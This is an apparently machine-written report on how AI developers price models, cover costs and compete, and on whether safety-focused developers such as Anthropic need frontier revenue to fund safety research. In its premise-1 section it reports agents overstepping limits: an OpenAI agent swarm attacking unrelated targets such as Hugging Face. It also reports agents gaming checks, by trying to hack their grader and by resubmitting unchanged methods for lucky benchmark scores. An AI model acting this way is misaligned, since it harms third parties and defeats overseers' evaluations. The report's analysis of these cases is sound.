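# Price competition and whether safety-focused AI developers can fund safety work and stay at the frontier

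## What AI developers sell, what it costs them, and which of them claim a safety mission

AI developers compete on price when they charge less than their rivals for models of similar ability. This matters for AI safety because some of the companies that build the most capable models defend their commercial business on safety grounds. They argue that useful research into the risks of advanced AI requires frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They also argue that building these models costs more than donors will give, so a company has to sell them, and that selling them gives the company influence over the rest of the industry. This only works if customers pay more than the models cost to run, and the price cuts of 2026 made it less clear that they will keep doing so.

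In this report, a safety-focused developer is a company that says reducing the risks of advanced AI is a main reason it exists. The term applies whether or not the company's conduct matches that claim.

### How developers charge for a model

Most frontier developers don't release their models. They run them on computers they own or rent and sell the answers. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, as distinct from training, the earlier work of producing the model. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually part of a word. A developer's list price is its published price per million tokens, with an input price for the text the customer sends and a higher output price for the text the model writes. Output costs more because a model can read the tokens of a request in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time.

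InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes three ways Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells access. Through the application programming interface, or API, a customer's software calls the model directly, and the customer pays for the tokens used with no minimum commitment. Large customers can reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Individuals can subscribe, from $20 a month. With subscriptions, the developer is somewhat like an insurer, because it charges a fixed price while the cost of serving each subscriber varies. At $20 a month, a subscriber who costs $5 to serve leaves a surplus of $15, and one who costs $40 produces a loss of $20. The developer sets usage limits to keep such losses rare.

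Much of the metered business runs through cloud companies, which resell the models alongside their own computing services. Marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Developers record these sales differently, which makes their accounts hard to compare. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts only its share of roughly 20 cents. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes both methods as defensible, but similar sales can differ fivefold in reported revenue, which also changes any margin calculated as a share of revenue.

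List prices also mislead because customers want a task done, such as reviewing a contract or fixing a bug, and the cost per task depends on how many tokens the model uses. In a hypothetical example, one model has list prices of $3 for input and $15 for output, and a second has list prices of $1 and $5. Both receive the same 20,000-token request. The first writes a 4,000-token reply. The second reasons at greater length before answering and writes 30,000 tokens, all of which the customer pays for. The request therefore costs more on the second model, despite its lower list prices.

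- First model: 20,000 input tokens cost 6 cents and 4,000 output tokens cost 6 cents, 12 cents in all.
- Second model: 20,000 input tokens cost 2 cents and 30,000 output tokens cost 15 cents, 17 cents in all.

The second model's list price is a third of the first's, but it costs about 40 percent more to use. Failures widen the gap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the customer retries until one works, the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*, so the expected cost per task is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. With success rates of 90 percent for the first model and 75 percent for the second, the task costs about 13 cents on the first and 23 cents on the second, excluding the cost of paying someone to detect failures.

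A model with a lower list price could just as easily cost less per job, and for simple jobs it often will, since it can answer them briefly and correctly. But list prices alone are very weak evidence of who is undercutting whom. The difference between list price and cost per job matters most for agents, which are systems that work through a job in many steps. An agent typically resends the record of its earlier steps with each new step, so its total input grows much faster than the number of steps, although developers commonly discount repeated text.

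### Three costs behind the price

The first cost is serving customers, which includes the chips, electricity and data centres used for inference, and it rises and falls with use. The second is training the next model. Most of that spending comes before the first sale and stays the same however many customers the model attracts. The third is research and staff, which covers scientists and their experiments as well as engineers, salespeople and lawyers. Safety research is in the same budget line as the research that makes models more capable.

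Suppose a developer sells a million jobs in a year at $10 each. Each job costs $4 to serve, and the developer also spends $5 million on training the next model and $3 million on research and staff. Its inference margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers, is 60 percent. But its operating result, the profit or loss after all running costs, including training and staff, is a loss of $2 million, or $2 per job.

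More sales can fix this, because the $8 million for training, research and staff does not grow with each job. But a price cut can cancel the gain from those extra sales.

| Invented example, in $ million | 1 million jobs at $10 | 2 million jobs at $10 | 2 million jobs at $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Serving customers | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Training the next model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research and staff | 3 | 3 | 3 |
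| Inference margin | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Operating result | −2 | +4 | −2 |

In the last column, the developer has doubled its sales but loses as much as it did at the start. To break even at $7, it would need about 2.7 million jobs, because each job contributes only $3 towards the $8 million. A developer whose serving costs fall along with its price avoids this problem. This is one reason a falling price is not by itself a sign of distress.

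It could also stop training, which would turn the loss in the first column into a profit of $3 million for as long as customers stayed with an ageing model. They may not stay long, since models released in the six months before September 2026 supplied more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica. For a company that means to remain at the frontier, training is closer to a recurring expense than an optional investment.

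In real accounts, an inference margin depends partly on how accountants divide computing costs, because developers use much the same chips to serve customers, train models and run experiments. Some published ratios do not separate these costs. Lorica's figure of $2.08 in revenue for each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the June quarter of 2026 includes training, so it understates what the company keeps after serving customers. Operating results also exclude financing items, which can be very large. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $1.26 billion and its net loss at $104 billion. Most of the difference came from non-cash changes in the accounting value of its financing instruments.

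The example also shows that a developer can pay for safety research without making a profit. Safety researchers' salaries are a running cost, which the company deducts when calculating its operating profit or loss. The developer in the first column employs safety staff while losing money, and investors cover the loss. Revenue affects how long that can continue and how much the developer has to promise investors in the meantime.

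### Four developers and where their money comes from

Anthropic gets money from both customers and investors. It is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives the purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply vote the safety mission away, but they can sell their shares, which matters to a company that expects to raise money again.

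Most of Anthropic's sales are to businesses. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, as the biggest driver of growth. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering, which closed on November 20, and about $26.0 billion more from investments by seven chip and cloud companies, both before fees. The total is about seven times the $16.3 billion in revenue that Lorica reports for the first half of the year. Since sales came close to covering running costs over the first nine months, the new capital is presumably meant to help pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy over the coming years.

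OpenAI originally planned to operate without investors of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger models. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in late 2024, OpenAI wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. It completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and replace the company's directors and held 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors held roughly 47 percent. This history is probably the best evidence that donations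 cannot pay for frontier models, though OpenAI had an interest in presenting it that way.

Much like Anthropic, OpenAI sells subscriptions and metered access and relies on investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (Yang, 2026). In the autumn it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion as AI shares fell and some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By November 12 it had raised $15 billion, according to a CNBC figure cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It plans to list its shares in 2027.

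Whether OpenAI counts as a safety-focused developer is a matter of degree. Its mission statement mentions benefit and only implies risk, but its leaders claim a safety focus elsewhere. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far systems may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each advance. The OpenAI Foundation also lists reducing the downsides of AI among its funding priorities. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring was two months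 old and the wealth consists of shares and rights to shares, but it shows that a foundation can hold a large stake in an AI developer without having a large safety budget.

Google DeepMind does not need to raise money from outsiders. It started in London in 2010 as an independent company, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and merged with its other main AI research group in 2023. It describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its parent, Alphabet, earns large profits from advertising and also sells cloud computing, so Google DeepMind can keep training frontier models even when they lose money, and Google can keep their prices low for longer than a rival that depends on model sales. However, Google DeepMind's safety work depends on a budget decision inside a much larger company, and Alphabet does not report the laboratory's income and costs separately. Alphabet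 also faces pressure. Its shares fell 12 percent in one day in late October 2026, after it published its results, as Dina notes.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Their founding statement gives safe superintelligence as the company's name, mission and product plan (Hetzner, 2024). SSI raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion. Within months its valuation had grown more than sixfold, although it had no product or stated business model (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*). In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, which SSI said was enough to increase its computing tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the sum (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's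 SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion, but doesn't make clear whether the total includes Nvidia's investment.

SSI is a weaker counterexample than it seems to the claim that a safety-focused developer must sell products. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its models are at the frontier, and Globes reported in August that some of its investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. One of them said then that a first model was days away, but SSI does not appear to have released one since. Its investors are still counting on future sales, as are buyers in Anthropic's share offering, but they face a longer wait for any return.

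The four also depend on one another's backers. Google bought shares in Anthropic's private sale and resells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. It has also invested in SSI and supplied it with chips. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and SSI. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has also bought Anthropic shares. A price war among developers therefore does not have clear winners and losers, because a company that undercuts Anthropic may also collect a share of Anthropic's sales.

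An AI developer can use surplus revenue from its customers to fund work that makes AI safer, but several things can prevent this. A rival with a similar model may force the price down towards the cost of running the model. If the price holds, the next training run may use up the surplus, and the one after that may cost more. A developer with money left over may spend it on capability research or more computing, or return it to shareholders. Extra money for safety research may also achieve little if the research is short of people, ideas or time instead.

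## The argument that safety work needs frontier revenue, premise by premise

Anthropic's case for selling frontier models on safety grounds runs through several documents. The earliest, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is mainly about research and hardly mentions revenue. In it, Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is the need for safety research on frontier systems, which requires an institution able to work with large models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commercial side explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He described a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly, in which Anthropic would show "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially" and AI companies would start to compete on safety. Wired had put the position more bluntly that June in a headline, *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making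 AI Safe*.

Taken together, the argument has five premises:

1. Important safety research needs frontier models.
2. Frontier models cost more than donors or governments will pay, so sales have to fund them.
3. A company that sells frontier models can influence its rivals and the law.
4. Others would build the technology anyway, so taking part adds little risk.
5. Commercial success does not wear away the company's priority on safety.

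The conclusion is that a safety-focused developer reduces the overall danger from AI by building frontier models and selling them.

Research and influence are separate benefits, so the argument could still hold if the company provided only one of them. It would probably fail if premise 4 were false, because a company that makes a dangerous race much faster may do more harm than its research can undo. Premise 2 explains why the company needs customers. If premise 5 is false, the benefits shrink just as the company gets the money and standing to deliver them.

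### Which safety research needs a frontier model

In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons why smaller models were not enough for safety research. First, the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge. Third, researchers need to know how a method's results change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could prove it.

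Several of these reasons depend on how capable a model is, not on whether it is the best available. If a safety method needs a certain level of ability, any model above that level will do, even if it is a year behind the frontier. A model a year behind the frontier in late 2026 is far more capable than anything that existed when Anthropic wrote its list. So this part of the case weakens as the frontier advances. The need to check new models for new dangers does not weaken in the same way, because someone has to check each one.

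That work also requires access to the model's parameters, which developers of closed models don't share. Anthropic noted in 2023 that access through an API, which lets researchers send the model questions, is not enough for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or for experiments that retrain the model.

The failure that most alarmed Amodei in 2026 came from frontier systems. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Researchers probably could not have discovered this by studying small models. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and does not sell any, was able to investigate it.

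Amodei has since committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators, such as METR staff, ongoing access like that of an employee, covering training processes as well as finished models. By November the company had begun working with them. If outside teams can examine frontier models from the inside, they don't have to build and sell models to do so. Access to a frontier model is therefore different from ownership of one, a distinction that premise 1 tends to blur. However, the evaluators need the developer's consent, which a developer that cared less about safety might not have given. Their job is also to check the developer's safety practices and assess its models, which is narrower than running a research programme on its computers.

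Amodei's account of the early years doesn't fit well with the company's 2023 position. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or scheme significantly. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Anthropic's place at the frontier in 2023 contributed less to alignment research than its document implied, and most of the value came from being there later. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. That supports the claim that researchers learn more from capable models, but it is also a reason not to hurry, since researchers who have years of material in current models don't urgently need the next one.

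Open-weight models remove the problem of access, because anyone can download their parameters and retrain them, but it is less clear how much researchers can learn from them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly from Anthropic, provides the best recent evidence. It tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

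For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It then received the retrained model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

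On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

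For premise 1, the cost matters at least as much as the result. Each agent used about $4 of API access an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Covering all ten failures would cost under $10,000, not counting chips, supporting agents or staff. A university group could afford that. It would need a strong commercial model as a research assistant, but it could rent one from any developer, with or without a safety mission. Price competition would help outside researchers by making tokens cheaper, though it would also reduce the developers' own surplus.

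All ten failures in the study already had public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or seemed too minor in weaker models, and that others may show up only when agents work for days. In such cases, automated researchers have no benchmark score to improve, and small models may never show the problem. The study also did not test whether the improvements last through heavy further training for other tasks.

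Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that much alignment research involves questions where people cannot easily tell right answers from wrong ones. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work that contains serious errors and lead a developer to wrongly believe a model is safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using benchmarks to judge what worked. Even so, their monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

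One of their experiments did need a developer's private model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. This experiment is much closer than the small-model work to the problem developers will face, where an existing model helps align its successor. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it without access to that early version. In a related experiment on open models, one of them with 72 billion parameters, agents also reduced all ten failures together. This is mild evidence that lessons from open models carry over to stronger ones.

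Theoretical work needs the least access to frontier models. Bowkis and colleagues' case about undetected errors, for example, rests on reasoning about how people supervise research, and it would be useful to a developer even if its authors had never trained a model. In 2023 Anthropic doubted that researchers could get far "from the armchair alone", though it did not dismiss such work. It gave the example that many researchers had expected neural networks, on theoretical grounds, to get stuck during training, but they mostly did not. Some of Anthropic's experiments did not need frontier models either. It planned to train traits such as deception into small models so that it could study those traits safely, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

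So premise 1 is true of less research than Anthropic's 2023 document suggests. Somebody has to examine each new frontier model from the inside and test whether safety methods still work on it. This supports having people who care about safety employed by or embedded in every frontier developer. It supports having a separate safety-focused developer only to the extent that the others would do the work badly or keep outsiders away.

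### Whether taking part speeds up the race

The prediction in the first half of premise 4, that others would build frontier AI without Anthropic, looks sound. In an interview with ChinaTalk after the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company able to make models at or near the frontier. Leaving out Anthropic, which he presumably included, at least three remain. But Anthropic's participation could still add significant risk, because competition from a strong developer may lead rivals to build the technology sooner or with less care.

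The work Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI is part of the reason others would now build frontier models without them, which also complicates the prediction. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that several of its founding team had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computing and data, and had led the work on GPT-3.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back did not prevent the rush into chatbots, but an earlier release might have started it several months sooner. If so, one company's restraint delayed the rush, even though others built the technology anyway.

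The argument can hold even if the developer speeds up the race somewhat. Suppose a developer's research and influence cut the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction *s*, and its effect on the race raises that chance by a fraction *a*. The risk is then (1 − *s*)(1 + *a*) times what it would have been without the developer. The developer reduces the risk on balance if *a* is smaller than *s*/(1 − *s*). If *s* is 10 percent, the break-even value of *a* is about 11 percent. Nobody has measured either quantity, and most of the dispute about Anthropic is about which is larger.

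The more Anthropic influences rivals' safety practices, the more it probably also speeds up their model releases. Its influence is supposed to work because rivals respond to what it does. A rival that copies one of its safety practices to avoid losing recruits will presumably also rush out its next model to avoid losing customers. Amodei (2026) calls this "a real tension" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

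Critics argue that Anthropic used to take this tension more seriously. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, left a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said pushed the frontier forward, and later releases have done the same. Some employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was an early working priority but never an explicit commitment.

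Anthropic's published statements from the time fit either account. In 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, but it did not promise to stay in second place. Whether Amodei misled anyone matters a great deal for trust in the company, but the change in conduct matters more for premise 4. Anthropic once waited for others to release first and now tries to lead, and any estimate of its effect on the race has to account for that.

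The objection has become sharper because developers now use AI to build better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 percent of its code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed further signs of haste that autumn, including deals for $500 billion of computing and Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That explains the timing, but the critics say that ordinary business is itself speeding up the race.

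Just before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement it had signed in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus gives them some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is one person's report of what acquaintances believe, so it is evidence of how far relations have broken down rather than of how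 large the risk is.

How much harm acceleration does depends on whether it shortens the time available for safety research. Suppose that AI models become worth studying for safety in year 5 and dangerous in year 8, so researchers have three years to work. If a new competitor brings both dates forward by a year, researchers still have three years, although lawmakers have lost one. If it makes progress steeper, so that the dates are year 4 and year 6, researchers have only two. If Amodei is right that extra time in 2023 would have been nearly useless, early acceleration that only brought both dates forward did little harm. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the interval between them. Amodei also writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the same reasoning, a developer that uses up even a few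 months of that time does serious harm.

Amodei's main defense of Anthropic's strategy is that not building the technology hands it to authoritarian powers. This is a reason for democratic countries not to stop altogether, but it is a weaker reason for any single American company to be at the frontier, since others would remain there if Anthropic slowed down.

He also points to choices that cost Anthropic money. Two of them affect the speed of AI development: Anthropic delayed a model called Mythos, and it supports export controls on technology that China could use to catch up. Both count in its favour, though delaying a model slows the field only if rivals do not use the time to overtake Anthropic.

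Another defence is that a developer could stop just before models become too dangerous to control, and use the time its lead gives it for alignment research. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, takes this to be Anthropic's real plan, but estimates that the lead will probably be less than a month, far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* also questions whether racing to automate research makes sense for a company that doesn't expect a real lead. CA23 allows that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but there would then be little need for alignment research, which would weaken much of premise 1.

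The remaining option is coordination. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with China. In November he outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that he is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he holds that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

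The evidence so far supports the prediction in premise 4 much better than the inference drawn from it. Others would build frontier AI anyway, but Anthropic has probably made the race faster, and its own case for slowing down implies that this is harmful. The argument therefore works only if the benefits from research and influence are large, whereas modest benefits would be enough if taking part were nearly harmless.

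### What would count for or against the other premises

The obvious way to test premise 2 is to compare the cost of staying at the frontier with the largest charitable and public budgets. In 2023 Anthropic observed that training the most capable systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Governments paid for both of those, so they could have paid for frontier training then if they had chosen to. Costs have since risen enormously, and OpenAI's history suggests that donors could not keep up even earlier. But the amount needed depends on premise 1. If embedded outsiders can do most of the research that needs a frontier model, donors would have to pay only for the evaluators and their experiments, not for training the model. If the research needs a developer of its own, funding depends on how much revenue is left after the cost of serving customers,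 and on whether price cuts eliminate that surplus.

Premise 3 needs evidence about timing and causes. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is an insider's recollection, though fairly specific. CA23, who thinks the overall strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Other causes are harder to rule out. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and a White House accord with AI companies then recommended similar steps. But both came after the attack by OpenAI's agents, which could have prompted the government to act anyway. A practice that rivals adopted without pressure from a recent scandal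 or a new law would be better evidence, and it would help to know whether Anthropic was ahead or behind at the time.

Even sincere statements of intent are weak evidence for premise 5. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If he is right, staff could keep believing in the mission while the company's priorities changed. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 people. Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the share listing to test that culture further.

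Decisions that cost money are better evidence, but they can often be explained in two ways. Strict safeguards against biological misuse lose some customers but may reassure others, and Amodei concedes that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list. The strongest evidence would be cases where Anthropic gave up sales it could have estimated in advance, when a cheaper rival was ready to take them.

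## Why model prices fall, and the price cuts of 2026

Premise 2 relies on sales to fund frontier models. But as rival products become interchangeable, buyers choose mainly on price, as they do with wheat or petrol. This process, called commoditization, pushes prices down towards the cost of serving customers.

### Why two rivals can be enough

The standard account of how far prices can fall goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 considered sellers that compete by setting prices. Suppose two developers have identical models, and each can serve the whole market. Each job costs $4 to serve, and customers choose whichever developer is cheaper. If both charge $10 and split a million jobs evenly, each makes a profit of $6 per job, or $3 million in total. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it wins all the customers and makes $5.9 million. The other now earns nothing, so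 it does better by charging $9.80.

The same reasoning applies at every price above $4. At a shared price *p* and a serving cost *c*, each developer earns (*p* − *c*)/2 for every job in the market. Undercutting by *e* changes that to *p* − *c* − *e*, which is higher whenever *e* is less than half of *p* − *c*. The undercutting stops only when the price equals the cost of serving one more job.

A price of $4 would leave an AI developer nothing for training, research or staff. If Bertrand's conditions held exactly, no developer could fund safety research from sales. Each would have to rely on money from investors or a parent company until enough rivals left the market for prices to recover.

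### How well the conditions fit AI models

The condition that customers switch freely fits some buyers very well. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that a programmer can try a new model by changing a setting in a coding tool. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to models from many developers, and changing models there takes one line of code. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), three in four of the gateway's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. By November, models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, as reported by Cawley (2026) in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. But companies use a gateway partly because they want to be able to switch, so these figures probably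 overstate how readily other customers switch.

It is harder to say whether the products are identical. Woolf finds new models difficult to tell apart except by "subjective vibes". Vercel's customers seem to identify which models can do a task, then choose among those on price. If so, the market has several tiers, and competition is fierce within each tier but weaker between tiers. In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of the gateway's spending with 30 percent of its tokens, which could not happen if buyers thought all tokens were alike.

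Developers also differ in what a job costs them. If one can serve it for $3 and its rival for $4, the cheaper developer can charge $3.99, win every customer and keep 99 cents per job. Research into efficient inference can therefore protect a surplus, but only until rivals catch up.

Of the conditions behind Bertrand's result, spare capacity fits the AI market worst. In the 1890s the economist Francis Edgeworth showed that the result fails when no seller can serve everyone. Suppose each developer has chips for only 600,000 of the million jobs. If one charges $4 and fills its capacity, the other can still charge $10 for the remaining 400,000 jobs, if customers will pay it. The second developer makes a profit of $2.4 million by keeping its price at $10 and nothing by matching the cut. Scarce computing capacity can therefore keep prices up even when the models are identical.

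Some of the developers' pricing suggests they may be short of computing capacity. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, its flagship in September, at the standard rate, at half that rate, and at double that rate for faster answers. A company might do this simply to charge impatient customers more, but it also makes sense if computing capacity is scarce at busy times. Anthropic also rations use with rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period, and it raised those limits when it cut prices in September.

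This protection may not last. When a model becomes more efficient to run, the same chips can serve more customers, which eases the shortage as well as lowering costs. Long contracts for computing can also push prices down. A developer with such a contract must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, so the extra cost of one more job is little more than electricity. If demand falls short, the developer has reason to accept almost any price above that. In that case, Anthropic's commitments to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing would raise its fixed costs and remove much of the floor under prices.

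Bertrand also assumed that firms set prices only once. AI developers publish their prices and compete every month, so each could hold back from a price cut because it expects its rivals to match it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not hold back for long before cutting prices.

### The cuts of 2026

Before the summer, prices both rose and fell. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 for input and $75 for output to $5 and $25, a change The Decoder attributed to growing price pressure. Anthropic kept that price through Opus 4.8. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, double the price of its predecessor, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). That spring the two companies' main models cost about the same, and both companies had found customers at that price.

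The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the customer sends again after the model has processed it, and developers charge less for it than for new input.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 | Same as GPT-5.5 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 | New small model |
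| June 30 | Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | Launch offer, permanent from August 10 |
| July 24 | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 | Input and output same as Opus 4.8 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 | Down 80% |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 | Down 20% |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 | Input down 20%, output down 33% |
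| September 1 | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 | Cached input down 75% from Fable 5 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | New flagship |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | Input and output down 20% from Opus 5 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | Half the August price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Input down 50%, output down 58% |
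| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | Cached input down 50% |
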